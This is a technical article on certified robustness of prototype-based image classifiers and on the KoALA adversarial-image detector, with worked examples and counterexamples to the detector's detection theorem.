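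Images are usually far from every prototype in many such irrelevant directions. On an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein found a mean hypothesis margin of 0.39 but a mean exact l2 radius of 1.99. For a model trained by Saralajew and colleagues' earlier method, the hypothesis margin certified 34.4% of MNIST digits at an l2 budget of 1.58, while the exact calculation certified 67.1%. Training directly on tighter bounds raised the certified share to 73.0%, compared with 62.8% for the network of Leino and colleagues.

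The same prototypes also have exact l-infinity certificates, which covered 85.8% of MNIST digits at a perturbation budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the best coverage was 35.2% at 2/255, for a classifier with 48.6% clean accuracy. Pixel-by-pixel distance poorly reflects what a photograph shows, which is the main reason to compare embeddings instead.

### Concentrated and spread-out gaps

Suppose a clean input lies exactly on its own prototype, p = c*, and write g = c* − ĉ for the gap between the prototypes. The l-infinity radius becomes ‖g‖₂² / (2‖g‖₁). Two gaps with the same Euclidean length can give very different results:

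- If the whole gap of length 1 lies in one feature, both norms are 1 and the radius is 0.5.
- If a gap of length 1 is spread evenly over 100 features, each feature differs by 0.1. The l1 norm is 10, so the radius is 1/20 = 0.05.

When two prototypes are an l2 distance of 1 apart, the l2 radius is 0.5 whether the gap lies in one feature or is spread evenly over 100. The l-infinity radius depends on the spread, because an l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full budget. If the gap lies in one feature, the radius is still 0.5, since changing the other 99 doesn't help. If the gap is spread evenly over 100 features, moving each by 0.05 brings the embedding to the midpoint between the prototypes. Over 512 features, the usual size of a ResNet-18 embedding, an evenly spread gap gives an l-infinity radius of only 0.022.

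Euclidean distance between prototypes doesn't determine l-infinity robustness. Saralajew and colleagues give a general conversion that divides a Euclidean hypothesis margin by the square root of the number of features. With 100 features, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.05. This is exact when the gap between prototypes is spread evenly over all the features, but ten times too small when the gap is concentrated in one.

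Moving prototypes further apart can reduce the radius. A gap of (1, 0) has a radius of 0.5. Adding a difference of 0.2 in the second feature raises the Euclidean distance from 1 to 1.02 but lowers the radius to 1.04/2.4 ≈ 0.43, because the new difference adds little to the clean margin and gives the attacker a second feature to exploit. In this example, the second difference must exceed 1 to raise the radius above 0.5. KoALA's theorem requires a large gap in a single feature, which is at least the right kind of gap for an l-infinity budget on features.

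Real embeddings do not lie exactly on their prototypes. If an embedding p is a fraction t of the way from c* to ĉ, its radius is 1 − 2t times the value at c*, so an embedding a quarter of the way to ĉ has half the radius. Moving the prototypes apart is therefore of limited use if the embeddings of each class are widely scattered.

### Two heads with the same prototypes

Suppose two heads use the same prototypes but give the features different positive weights. A head with weights a₁, a₂, … compares the squared distances Σ aᵢ(pᵢ − cᵢ)², and its margin is

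$$M_a(\delta)=M_a(0)+2\sum_i a_i\,(c^*_i-\hat c_i)\,\delta_i.$$

Because every weight is positive, each term has the same sign as (c*ᵢ − ĉᵢ)δᵢ. The perturbation δ = −ε·sign(c* − ĉ) makes every term as negative as the budget allows, so the same attack is the strongest against both heads.

For example, let c* − ĉ = (0.4, 0.2) and p = c*. With weights (1, 1), the clean margin is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2 and falls by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per unit of ε, so the radius is 0.167. With weights (4, 1), the clean margin is 0.68 and falls by 3.6 per unit of ε, so the radius is 0.189. Moving both features down by 0.18 fools only the head with weights (1, 1). Moving them down by 0.19 fools both heads, because the margins become −0.028 and −0.004.

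The joint radius is 0.189, the same as for the head with weights (4, 1) alone. The other head does not increase it, because linear heads with shared prototypes and positive weights never have gradients of opposite sign at any coordinate. With more than two classes, this calculation gives only a lower bound on the joint radius, as it does for other linear heads.

The argument extends beyond weighted Euclidean distance. In proving their complexity results, Voráček and Hein show that moving every coordinate by ε in the rival's direction is a worst l-infinity change for every lp distance, a family that includes Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute differences and the largest difference. Two heads that use different lp distances with the same prototypes therefore share a worst perturbation.

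KL divergence behaves in the same way. Li and Shoukry define it as KL(c‖p) = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ), with the prototype first. When one subtracts the true prototype's divergence from the rival's, everything that involves p collects into a single sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat c\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(c^*\|\,p)=\text{constant}+\sum_i (c^*_i-\hat c_i)\log p_i.$$

The logarithm of pᵢ increases with pᵢ, so raising a feature increases the KL margin where the true prototype is larger than the rival and decreases it where the true prototype is smaller. The Euclidean margin changes in the same direction but by a different amount, because a change to a small feature moves its logarithm more than the same change to a large one. Therefore, if features can vary independently and stay positive, a KL head and a Euclidean head with the same prototypes have a joint radius for two classes no larger than that of the better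 head alone.

### When the worst perturbations differ

KoALA normalises its embeddings so that the features are positive and sum to one. Any change to the features must therefore sum to zero, so an attacker generally cannot move every feature by the full ε toward the rival class. The attacker has to choose which features to move, and the best choice may differ between the two heads.

Let c* = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and ĉ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with p = c*. One head has weights (3, 1, 1) and the other has weights (1, 3, 1). Both heads have a clean margin of 0.08. The table gives the exact radii with and without the constraint.

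| Allowed changes | Radius of each head | Joint radius |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of up to ε per feature | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Only changes that sum to zero | 0.08 | 0.1 |

Without the sum-to-one constraint, both heads are weakest against (−ε, −ε, +ε). With the constraint, an attack that raises the third feature by ε must lower the other two by a total of ε. The best attack on the head with weights (3, 1, 1) lowers only the first feature, and the best attack on the other head lowers only the second. The best joint attack splits the reduction equally and needs a budget of 0.1, 25% more than either head's own radius. So the constraint can make a second head useful, although the gain depends on how differently the heads rank the features.

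The shared attack also requires each margin to move steadily in one direction as a feature moves towards the rival. KoALA's count of changed features does not have this property, because it includes only features that differ from a prototype by more than a threshold of τ times the mean difference. Suppose four features each differ from a prototype by 0.1 and τ is 0.75, the value Li and Shoukry use. The threshold is 0.075, so the count is 4. If the first feature moves further away, to a difference of 0.5, the mean rises to 0.2 and the threshold to 0.15. The other three features no longer count, so the total drops to 1, which indicates a much closer match even though the embedding has moved away from the prototype.

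An attack on this kind of head may differ from an attack on a KL head, so the pair might have a larger joint radius than either head alone. The same irregularity could also help the attacker, since one large change can alter the status of many features at once. Breaking the shared attack removes one reason the pair could not do better, but it doesn't prove that the pair does.

When the budget applies to pixels, the encoder also matters. One pixel usually affects many features at once, so the attacker may be unable to move each feature in its worst direction. In the earlier example with gap (0.4, 0.2), brightening a certain pixel by one unit might raise the first feature by 1 and lower the second by 3. The margin would then change in proportion to 1 × 0.4 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 for the head with weights (1, 1), and 4 × 0.4 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 × 3 = 1 for the head with weights (4, 1). Because the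 same change lowers one head's margin and raises the other's, a pair that gains nothing in feature space may have a larger joint radius in pixel space.

The encoder can also make a feature-space certificate almost worthless against pixel attacks. Voráček and Hein trained prototypes in the feature space of LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity built on a fixed neural network. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5% at the LPIPS budget they used to compare it with earlier work. Under l-infinity attacks on the pixels, its accuracy fell to 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Small pixel changes had produced feature changes larger than the certificate covers.

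Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that a hypothesis margin in embedding space carries no information about pixels unless something limits how much the encoder can stretch distances. If there is such a limit, one can divide the margin by it. They also note that forcing the encoder to stretch less shrinks the distances between embeddings, and the margin with them. Conversely, multiplying every feature by ten puts Euclidean prototypes ten times further apart, but the same pixel perturbations still fool the classifier. The distance between prototypes must therefore be large relative to the feature changes that an allowed pixel perturbation can cause, so no fixed distance is enough by itself.

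### Training prototypes to lie further apart

Training directly on the hypothesis margin can enlarge it. Saralajew and colleagues use a triplet loss, which takes the difference between an input's distances to its nearest wrong prototype and its nearest right one, and decreases as this difference grows. With a term of 2ε added, the loss reaches zero exactly when the hypothesis margin is at least ε. A version that divides the difference by the sum of the two distances often gave higher certified accuracy, even though it has no target budget. A prototype model they trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, had higher accuracy on clean MNIST digits (98.3% against 96.3%), but its accuracy was zero under attack at a budget of 0.3.

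Another approach fixes the prototypes before training. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) place the class centres as far apart as possible, then train the encoder to minimise the squared distance between each embedding and the centre of its class. They argue that cross-entropy depends only on differences between class scores, so it lets the embeddings spread out thinly. In their tests, their method was more robust than cross-entropy training, including under attacks adapted to the defence.

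Pang and colleagues also show that an ordinary softmax output layer is equivalent to a nearest-centre rule with an added bias for each class, where each class's centre is half its weight vector. One can therefore measure how far apart the prototypes are in any standard network by comparing the weight vectors of its last layer.

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) made such measurements for several training methods in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. Their method, Adv-DPNP, uses the same vectors as prototypes and output weights, and adds a loss that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. It trains on both clean and attacked images, but only clean images move the prototypes. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. TRADES, MART and AT-HE are variants of adversarial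 training, which trains a network on attacked images.

| Training method | Smallest angle between two prototypes | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.5° | 0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 64.9° | 48.2% |
| MART | 58.5° | 48.2% |
| AT-HE | 73.2° | 47.3% |
| TRADES | 74.1° | 49.0% |
| Adv-DPNP | 94.5° | 49.2% |

With ten classes, the smallest angle between prototypes can be at most 96.4°, so Adv-DPNP's prototypes are almost as far apart as possible. For prototypes of equal length, increasing this angle from 64.9° to 94.5° increases the distance between the closest pair by 37%. However, robust accuracy rose by only one percentage point over plain adversarial training. That gain may have other causes, since Adv-DPNP also pulls embeddings towards their prototypes and penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Clean accuracy rose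 by a similar amount, from 83.8% to 84.6%.

The results on CIFAR-100 are much the same. Adv-DPNP widened the smallest angle from 53.0° to 89.5°, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.0% to 25.4%. AT-HE did slightly better, at 25.7%, with an angle of only 60.0°.

Standard training on CIFAR-10 placed prototypes further apart than any other method except Adv-DPNP, but its accuracy under attack was zero. Its clean embeddings were also the most tightly clustered. One measure that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues use is the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between them, where lower is better. On clean images, the ratio was 0.029 for the standard network and 0.059 for Adv-DPNP. Under a PGD attack, it rose about twentyfold to 0.597 for the standard network, but only to 0.084 for Adv-DPNP. The arrangement of clean embeddings and prototypes is evidently a poor predictor of how far an attack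 can move an embedding. That depends on the encoder, and adversarial training seems to help mainly by making the encoder less sensitive.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) argues that the choice of head also matters. In CIFAR-10 tests with ordinarily trained networks, accuracy under small l-infinity attacks collapsed with a standard output layer but stayed high with a Euclidean prototype head. According to Wang, this is because a feature change usually alters a Euclidean distance by a smaller percentage than it alters an inner product, the score that a standard layer computes.

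This explanation is incomplete, because labels depend on differences between scores. Adding a constant to every class's distance makes each percentage change smaller without moving any decision boundary. With one prototype per class, a Euclidean head has linear decision boundaries, so a standard output layer with suitable weights and biases would give the same labels for the same embeddings. The observed difference must then come from how the networks were trained or from how well the attack worked on each. Wang accounts for the second possibility when testing a more elaborate method in the same paper, one that builds prototypes partly from a standard layer's predictions. Abrupt changes in that method can mislead gradient attacks and make it look more robust than it is, so Wang also attacks it through substitute models.

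In KoALA+, a variant of KoALA, Li and Shoukry tried to separate the class prototypes by adding features. KoALA+ appends a short code to each prototype, such as a list of zeros with a single one in the position for that class, and trains extra encoder outputs to reproduce the code. Two such codes differ by 1 in each of two features. This concentrates the added gap in those two features, which helps most against an l-infinity budget on features. In tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks at 2/255, the share of images that the detector correctly classified as clean or attacked rose from 88% to 96%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 81% to 97%.

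These gains are much larger than Adv-DPNP's, but they are gains in detection, and separation may not have caused them. The added features also let KoALA+ use a third check, based on cosine similarity, which gives it another way to detect a disagreement. An attacker can also target the network that produces the code features. If a pixel perturbation makes that network output the rival class's code, it crosses the added gap, however wide the gap is.

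## A detector that compares KL divergence with a count of changed features

Li and Shoukry posted KoALA ("KL-L0 Adversarial detection via Label Agreement") in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. According to Li's project page, *Adversarial Robustness*, most detectors do well in tests but have no formal guarantee, so an attacker who adapts to them can evade them. KoALA is meant to provide such a guarantee, and it needs neither a new architecture nor training on attacked images.

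### From picture to label

The detector handles a picture in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the picture into an embedding. For CIFAR-10, the encoder is a ResNet-18 without its final classification layer.
2. A normalisation step makes the features positive and makes them sum to one, so that the embedding has the form of a probability distribution.
3. The KL head and the L0-count head each compare the embedding with every class prototype and pick the closest one by their own measure.
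4. KoALA applies the agreement rule to the two labels.

Each CIFAR-10 prototype is the mean embedding of a class's training pictures. Li and Shoukry also built a version on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. In that version, the prototype for a class is the text embedding of "a photo of" followed by the class name, so it doesn't depend on example pictures.

Sharing one encoder keeps the running time low. The ResNet-18 version took 0.32 seconds for a batch of 128 images, compared with 0.27 seconds for the classifier alone.

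### The two measures

Write c for a prototype, p for the embedding and d for the number of features. The KL head uses

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\log\frac{c_i}{p_i}.$$

Each feature contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its prototype value to its embedding value, weighted by the prototype value. A feature that is large in the prototype but small in the embedding therefore adds a lot to the divergence. For example, a feature with value 0.5 in the prototype and 0.05 in the embedding adds 1.15, while swapping the two values subtracts 0.12. The total is never negative, although single terms can be, and it equals zero only if the two vectors are identical. The features have to be positive because the divergence is infinite if the embedding has a zero where the prototype does not.

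The L0-count head uses

$$L_0(c,p)=\#\{\,i: |c_i-p_i|>\tau\,\mu(c,p)\,\},\qquad \mu(c,p)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}|c_i-p_i|.$$

Here # means "the number of", μ is the mean difference between the two vectors, and τ is 0.75.

Despite its name, this measure differs from the usual l0 norm, which counts every nonzero entry. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) call the usual version unsuited to most practical uses, because it treats tiny and large values the same and any noise makes it meaningless. Two real embeddings differ at least slightly in nearly every feature, so an ordinary count would be close to d for every class. A common remedy is to count only entries above a fixed threshold, but Hurley and Rickard note that the result then depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

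KoALA's threshold adjusts to each pair of vectors, so the count contains no information about how far apart they are. If every difference becomes ten times larger, the mean and the threshold do too, and the count stays the same. Hurley and Rickard list this kind of scale invariance among the properties a measure of sparsity should have, since sparsity concerns how a total is distributed and not how large it is. It is a strange property for a measure of distance. The L0-count head effectively picks the prototype whose difference from the embedding is concentrated in the fewest features, however large that difference is.

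Neither measure is a metric in the mathematical sense, since both violate the triangle inequality. KL divergence isn't symmetric either. It is 0.51 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), but 0.37 in the other direction. From (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) it is 0.09, and from there to (0.9, 0.1) it is 0.15, so the two steps add up to less than half of 0.51.

The count is symmetric, but it too violates the triangle inequality. All four differences between (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) are equal, so the count is 4. Going through (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) gives counts of 1 and 2, which add up to 3. When τ is below 1, the count is zero only for an exact match, because the largest difference always exceeds the threshold unless all differences are zero. At τ = 1, another value that Li and Shoukry tried, four equal nonzero differences would also give a count of zero.

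### Why these two

Li and Shoukry argue that an attacker with a limited budget can make small changes to many features or concentrate the budget on a few. They describe KL divergence as sensitive to dense, low-amplitude shifts and the count of changed features as designed for sparse, high-impact changes.

In a KL divergence, many small changes add up. If 500 features each move slightly in the rival's direction, the KL head may switch to the rival although no single feature has moved far. The count changes only when a feature crosses the threshold, so the L0-count head should keep its label. A large change to one or two features can push them across the threshold, but it alters only one or two terms of the KL sum. On this reasoning, a perturbation that fools one head should not change the other's label, and the disagreement reveals the attack. Li and Shoukry state this argument as a theorem.

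The argument about the count is the weaker half, because the threshold is relative. When an embedding lies close to its prototype, the differences and the threshold are all small, so a change spread thinly across the features can push many of them over the threshold.

### An example with four features

In this example, the two prototypes are A = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5), and a clean picture of class A has the embedding p = (0.47, 0.21, 0.21, 0.11).

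- **Count to A.** The differences are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.015 and the threshold is 0.75 × 0.015 ≈ 0.011. Only the first feature exceeds it, so the count is 1.
- **Count to B.** The differences are 0.37, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.39, the mean is 0.195 and the threshold is about 0.146. Two features exceed it.
- **KL to A.** The four terms are 0.031, −0.010, −0.010 and −0.010, which sum to about 0.002 before rounding.
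- **KL to B.** The terms are −0.155, −0.010, −0.010 and 0.757, which sum to about 0.583.

Both heads pick A, and the detector accepts the label. The table adds three altered embeddings.

| Embedding | KL to A | KL to B | Count to A | Count to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.47, 0.21, 0.21, 0.11), clean | 0.002 | 0.583 | 1 | 2 | Accepts A |
| (0.48, 0.21, 0.21, 0.10) | 0.001 | 0.628 | 3 | 2 | Rejects |
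| (0.17, 0.32, 0.32, 0.19) | 0.287 | 0.243 | 1 | 3 | Rejects |
| (0.20, 0.29, 0.29, 0.22) | 0.231 | 0.193 | 2 | 1 | Accepts B |

The third row shows the mechanism Li and Shoukry have in mind. The attacker has moved the embedding far enough for the KL head to switch to B, but the embedding now differs from A mostly by a large amount in the first feature. The L0-count head still outputs A, so the detector raises the alarm.

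In the second row, two features of the embedding have moved towards A by only 0.01. The KL head's confidence in A increases. But the last feature now matches A exactly, which lowers the mean difference from 0.015 to 0.01. The two middle features haven't changed, but their differences now exceed the lower threshold, so the L0-count head switches to B. If this embedding came from an unaltered picture of class A, the rejection would be a false alarm.

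The last row is an undetected error. It is within 0.03 of the third row in every feature, and its largest change from the clean embedding is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the third row. So an attacker who could change each feature by up to 0.27, while keeping the sum at one, could cause an error that this pair doesn't detect.

### Fine-tuning on clean pictures

An ordinary encoder doesn't suit these measures. Without fine-tuning, the ResNet-18 version had a clean accuracy of about 5%, which Li and Shoukry attributed to frequent false alarms. Fine-tuning on only clean images raised the accuracy to 74%. It trains the encoder to give high similarity to matching pairs of an image and a prototype, and low similarity to non-matching pairs.

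For the KL head, the similarity is exp(−KL), which is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 as the divergence grows. The loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions. For a matching pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the similarity, which equals the KL divergence. For a mismatched pair, the loss falls as the divergence grows, from 2.35 at a divergence of 0.1 to 0.05 at a divergence of 3.

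The count causes more trouble. Training works by following gradients, and a count has none to follow, because it stays flat until a feature crosses the threshold and then jumps. Li and Shoukry therefore replace each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\widehat{L_0}(c,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma\!\left(\frac{|c_i-p_i|-\tau\,\mu(c,p)}{\phi}\right),\qquad \mathrm{sim}_{L_0}(c,p)=1-\frac{\widehat{L_0}(c,p)}{d}.$$

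The parameter φ, set to 0.1, controls how gradual the step is. The total loss weights the count part by 0.9 and the KL part by 0.1, because Li and Shoukry found the count harder to optimise.

The formula suggests a reason. For an exact match, every difference and the threshold are zero, so each sigmoid returns 0.5 and the similarity is 0.5 instead of 1. With 512 features that sum to one, very few differences can be large compared with φ = 0.1, so the similarity stays between 0.49 and 0.51 for every possible picture and prototype. Such features can't produce the values near 1 and near 0 that the loss requires.

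The sigmoid is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. With τ = 0.75, the smoothed count is roughly 256 + 0.625‖c − p‖₁, which is linear in the l1 distance. If training uses the same normalised features as the detector, this part of the loss mostly pulls embeddings towards their own prototypes and away from the others in l1 distance. That may well help both heads, but it is a different goal from reducing the number of features above the threshold.

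### KoALA+

The class code that KoALA+ appends to each prototype has k features. If k is at least the number of classes, each class's code has a 1 in a different position and 0s elsewhere. If k is smaller, Li and Shoukry number the classes in binary, so with k = 3 the first three classes get 000, 001 and 010. This requires 2ᵏ to be at least the number of classes, so four features would be enough for CIFAR-10, though the default is ten.

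Binary codes can separate the classes less, because two codes may differ in only one feature, as 000 and 001 do. Li and Shoukry freeze the existing encoder and train a small additional output to produce the code from an image, using a loss based on cosine similarity. The cosine head then picks the prototype at the smallest angle to the extended embedding.

The argument for KoALA+ again relies on the attacker's limited budget. An attacker has to turn the extended embedding towards the wrong prototype while also getting past the KL and L0-count heads, and budget used for one task may not be available for the other. This holds only to the extent that the tasks require different perturbations, and at one point they coincide.

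### The limit set by the wrong prototype

If the attacker moves the embedding exactly onto the wrong prototype ĉ, the KL divergence from ĉ and the count are both zero. Every other prototype has a positive divergence and, with τ below 1, a positive count. Both heads therefore pick ĉ, and the detector accepts the wrong label. The cosine head of KoALA+ also picks ĉ if the attacker reproduces the code as well, since the angle to ĉ is zero.

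So if the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, subject only to the normalisation, no joint certificate can hold once ε reaches the l-infinity distance (the largest single-feature difference) between the clean embedding and the nearest wrong prototype. In the four-feature example that distance is 0.39, and the last row of the table shows that 0.27 is already enough to rule out a certificate. Replacing KL divergence or the count with another measure that is zero at an exact match and positive elsewhere does not raise this limit, and neither does adding more heads of this kind.

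An attacker who lands near a prototype succeeds less reliably than one who lands exactly on it, because the count ignores the size of each difference. The embedding (0.10, 0.21, 0.21, 0.48) is within 0.02 of B in every feature, but its count is 3 relative to B and 2 relative to A, so the heads disagree. At (0.11, 0.21, 0.21, 0.47), which is slightly further from B, the count relative to B is 1 and the detector accepts B. An attacker who can't reach the prototype exactly therefore has to confine the remaining difference to few features.

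Instead of reaching the prototype, an attacker can more easily copy the embedding of any ordinary rival-class image that the detector accepts and labels correctly. Both heads give the rival's label on that embedding, so copying it fools the pair as surely as reaching the prototype would. This works against any two heads that take the same features as input, whatever they compute from them.

Attacks of this kind predate KoALA. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes one that Sabour and colleagues devised, called *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. It starts from a source picture and a target picture of another class, and searches for a change to the source, within an l-infinity bound on the pixels, that makes the network's hidden features resemble those of the target. The attacker must choose a layer but needs no target label. When Sabour and colleagues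 turned the manipulated features back into pictures, the results looked like the target.

An attack needs only an embedding close to the wrong class's prototype. An exact match may be impossible at any budget, because the prototype is an average over thousands of pictures and perhaps no single picture has that embedding. Whether pixel changes of 2/255 can bring KoALA's embeddings close enough depends on the encoder, but nothing in the two heads prevents the attack. A guarantee for the pair can hold only where the allowed feature changes cannot reach any embedding that both heads assign to the same wrong class.

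## Does the proof of guaranteed detection hold?

Li and Shoukry write that, if the feature space has the right structure, detection is "not a probabilistic outcome but a mathematical certainty". This claim rests on Theorem 3.1, which they prove in an appendix. The checks below are original calculations and do not come from a published review. They show errors at each stage of the proof and give a small example that meets every condition of the theorem, yet has a perturbation that fools both heads.

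Li's *cv* and the project page, *Adversarial Robustness*, both list the paper as a preprint under review at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The project page also says the detector has "rigorous mathematical proofs". Neither page mentions a decision, a published review or a correction, but the revised preprint corrects one assumption of the theorem.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Write p* for the clean embedding, δ for the change an attacker makes to it, and p̂ = p* + δ for the result. As before, c* is the true class's prototype and ĉ is a rival's. The theorem has four assumptions:

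- **A1:** Embeddings and prototypes have positive features that sum to one.
- **A2:** The change has a limited size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The proof measures size by Euclidean length.
- **A3:** No feature changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value, so |δᵢ| ≤ (3/16)p*ᵢ.
- **A4:** Both heads label the clean embedding correctly.

The theorem states that if these hold and the two prototypes differ by more than a threshold Γ in at least one feature, then no change within the budget makes both heads favour the rival. If the threshold condition held for every rival class, this would be a joint certificate, although for a budget on features rather than pixels.

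A3 restricts the attacker more than it may seem to. With 512 features that sum to one, the average feature is about 0.002, and A3 lets a feature of that size change by less than 0.0004. A3 also rules out the undetected error in the earlier four-feature example, where the first feature lost 57% of its value and the last one doubled.

In the first version of the paper, A3 allowed a feature to change by up to 3/2 of its value, so a feature could become negative, which contradicts A1. The revision reduced the limit to 3/16 to repair one inequality in the argument about the KL head.

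### What it takes to fool the KL head

Let K be the clean KL margin, KL(ĉ‖p*) − KL(c*‖p*), which is positive by A4. The attack changes this margin only through the logarithms of the features. The KL head therefore favours the rival, or ties, exactly when

$$\sum_i(\hat c_i-c^*_i)\,\log\frac{\hat p_i}{p^*_i}\;\ge\;K.$$

Li and Shoukry derive this condition correctly. They then simplify it in Proposition F.1, which states that every successful attack on the KL head satisfies

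$$\sum_i v_i\,\delta_i > K,\qquad v_i=\frac{\hat c_i-c^*_i}{p^*_i}.$$

This version is linear in δ, which makes the rest of the proof much easier. It comes from writing each ratio p̂ᵢ/p*ᵢ as 1 + x, where x = δᵢ/p*ᵢ is the relative change, and replacing log(1 + x) with x.

Since log(1 + x) is never larger than x, replacing log(1 + x) with x can only increase a term whose coefficient ĉᵢ − c*ᵢ is positive, and can only decrease a term whose coefficient is negative. The entries of each prototype sum to one, so if two prototypes differ, at least one coefficient is negative. The linear sum can therefore be less than K even when the attack succeeds.

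Two features are enough for a counterexample. Let the clean embedding equal its prototype, c* = p* = (0.1, 0.9), with the rival at ĉ = (0.065, 0.935). The attacker moves the embedding to (0.0815, 0.9185), which changes the first feature by 18.5% and so satisfies A3.

- **Result of the attack:** The divergence is 0.00194 from the rival's prototype and 0.00214 from the true one, so the KL head switches to the rival.
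- **Exact condition:** The sum of logarithms is 0.00787, which exceeds the clean margin K of 0.00767.
- **Proposition F.1:** The linear sum is 0.00719, which is below K, so the proposition rules out an attack that succeeds.

Tightening A3 did not fix the sign error, which comes after the only step in F.1 that uses A3. That step shows that log(1 + x) ≤ x, which holds for every x > −1 even without A3. The derivation of this inequality was wrong in the first version and is correct in the revised one.

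The repair is to keep the logarithms. A linear version is also possible with a correction for the features in which the rival's prototype is smaller. Under A3, log(1 + x) is at least x − 0.573x², so every successful attack satisfies

$$\sum_i v_i\delta_i+0.573\sum_{i:\,\hat c_i<c^*_i}(c^*_i-\hat c_i)\left(\frac{\delta_i}{p^*_i}\right)^2\ge K.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.00788, which is above K, as it should be. The correction is small here, and this error is the easiest one in the proof to fix.

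### What it takes to fool the count head

On a clean embedding, D more features count against the rival's prototype than against the true one. An attacker has to reduce this excess to zero or below, because Li and Shoukry treat a tie as a successful attack.

A feature starts or stops counting when its difference from a prototype crosses the threshold, τ times the mean difference. Changing the feature by δᵢ moves its own difference by at most |δᵢ|. The whole perturbation moves the threshold by at most τ‖δ‖₁/d. So if the difference starts at a distance s from the threshold, the feature can cross only if

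$$|\delta_i|\;\ge\;s-\frac{\tau\|\delta\|_1}{d}.$$

This bound is correct. Each feature has one such bound for the true prototype and one for the rival prototype, and the smaller of the two is the required change, mᵢ. According to Proposition F.2, a successful attack makes the required change in at least D features.

The number D is too large, because one feature can lower the excess by two. It can stop counting against the rival and start counting against the true class at the same time. For example, let

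- c* = p* = (0.100, 0.150, 0.500, 0.250),
- ĉ = (0.118, 0.132, 0.500, 0.250),
- p̂ = (0.118, 0.150, 0.482, 0.250).

With τ = 0.75, the clean counts are 0 for the true prototype and 2 for the rival, so the excess is D = 2. After the attack, both counts are 2, so the excess is 0. The first feature causes this entire drop by moving from the true prototype's value to the rival's, which raises the true prototype's count by one and lowers the rival's by one. The third feature now counts against both prototypes, so it leaves the excess unchanged.

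In general, the argument supports only half of D, rounded up. The theorem still follows, because it needs only the case where D is 1, which this correction doesn't change. The correction does matter for any version that relies on many separating features.

The required change can also be zero or negative, because the threshold may move past a feature that the attacker has not changed. This happened in the four-feature example, where a change of 0.01 to each outer feature made the two middle ones count against the true prototype. Their differences were 0.00125 from the threshold, and the threshold can move by up to 0.00375 under the bound, so their required change is −0.0025.

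When the required change in a feature is negative, F.2 does not require the attacker to change that feature. But the proposition also bounds how far the other features can move by subtracting the squares of the required changes from ε². Squaring a negative requirement makes it positive, so the formula reduces the attacker's budget for changes the attacker never had to make. Replacing negative requirements with zero fixes this but weakens the result.

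### Why one budget should not cover both attacks

Proposition F.3 combines the two requirements. To fool the KL head, the attacker tries to make v·δ, the linear sum in F.1, as large as possible. Under a Euclidean budget, its maximum is ε‖v‖, which the attacker reaches by changing each feature in proportion to its entry in v. To fool the count head, the attacker may have to change some features by more than this, which leaves less budget for the others and lowers v·δ. If the largest v·δ that still fools the count head is below K, the attacker cannot fool both heads.

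This is a reasonable plan for a proof, but it depends on the Euclidean budget. Under an l-infinity budget on features, a large change to one feature does not reduce how much the others can change, so there is no such trade-off.

The plan requires the largest v·δ that any attacker can reach while meeting the count requirement. Li and Shoukry's formula for this maximum can give too low a value. When a feature has to move further, the formula sets its change to +mᵢ even if vᵢ is negative. The count requirement concerns only the size of the change, so an attacker would choose −mᵢ instead.

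Suppose v = (−0.6, 0.8), the budget is 1, and the required changes are 0.7 for the first feature and 3 for the second. Only the first change is within the budget.

- The attacker lowers the first feature by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.714, which gives v·δ = 0.42 + 0.571 = 0.99.
- The formula raises the first feature by 0.7, which gives −0.42 + 0.571 = 0.15.

If K were 0.5, the formula would rule out the attack, even though the attacker has nearly twice the v·δ that F.1 requires.

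A smaller error is that the formula leaves features that already meet their requirements at their original values and shrinks only the rest. An attacker does better by shrinking all the unforced features in the same proportion, as long as the requirements still hold. With v = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), a budget of 1, and an attacker who must meet two of the required changes 0.5, 0.7 and 2, the formula gives 0.985, but the true maximum is 0.992.

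Li and Shoukry justify the formula by showing that their construction satisfies the same Lagrange conditions (equations that hold at any constrained maximum) as the original problem. But points other than the maximum can also satisfy these conditions here, because requiring a feature to change by at least mᵢ in either direction leaves two separate regions, and each can contain a solution. The point with the wrong sign in the example above is one such solution.

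F.3 also omits the requirement that the changes sum to zero. This omission is harmless because it gives the attacker more freedom than A1 allows.

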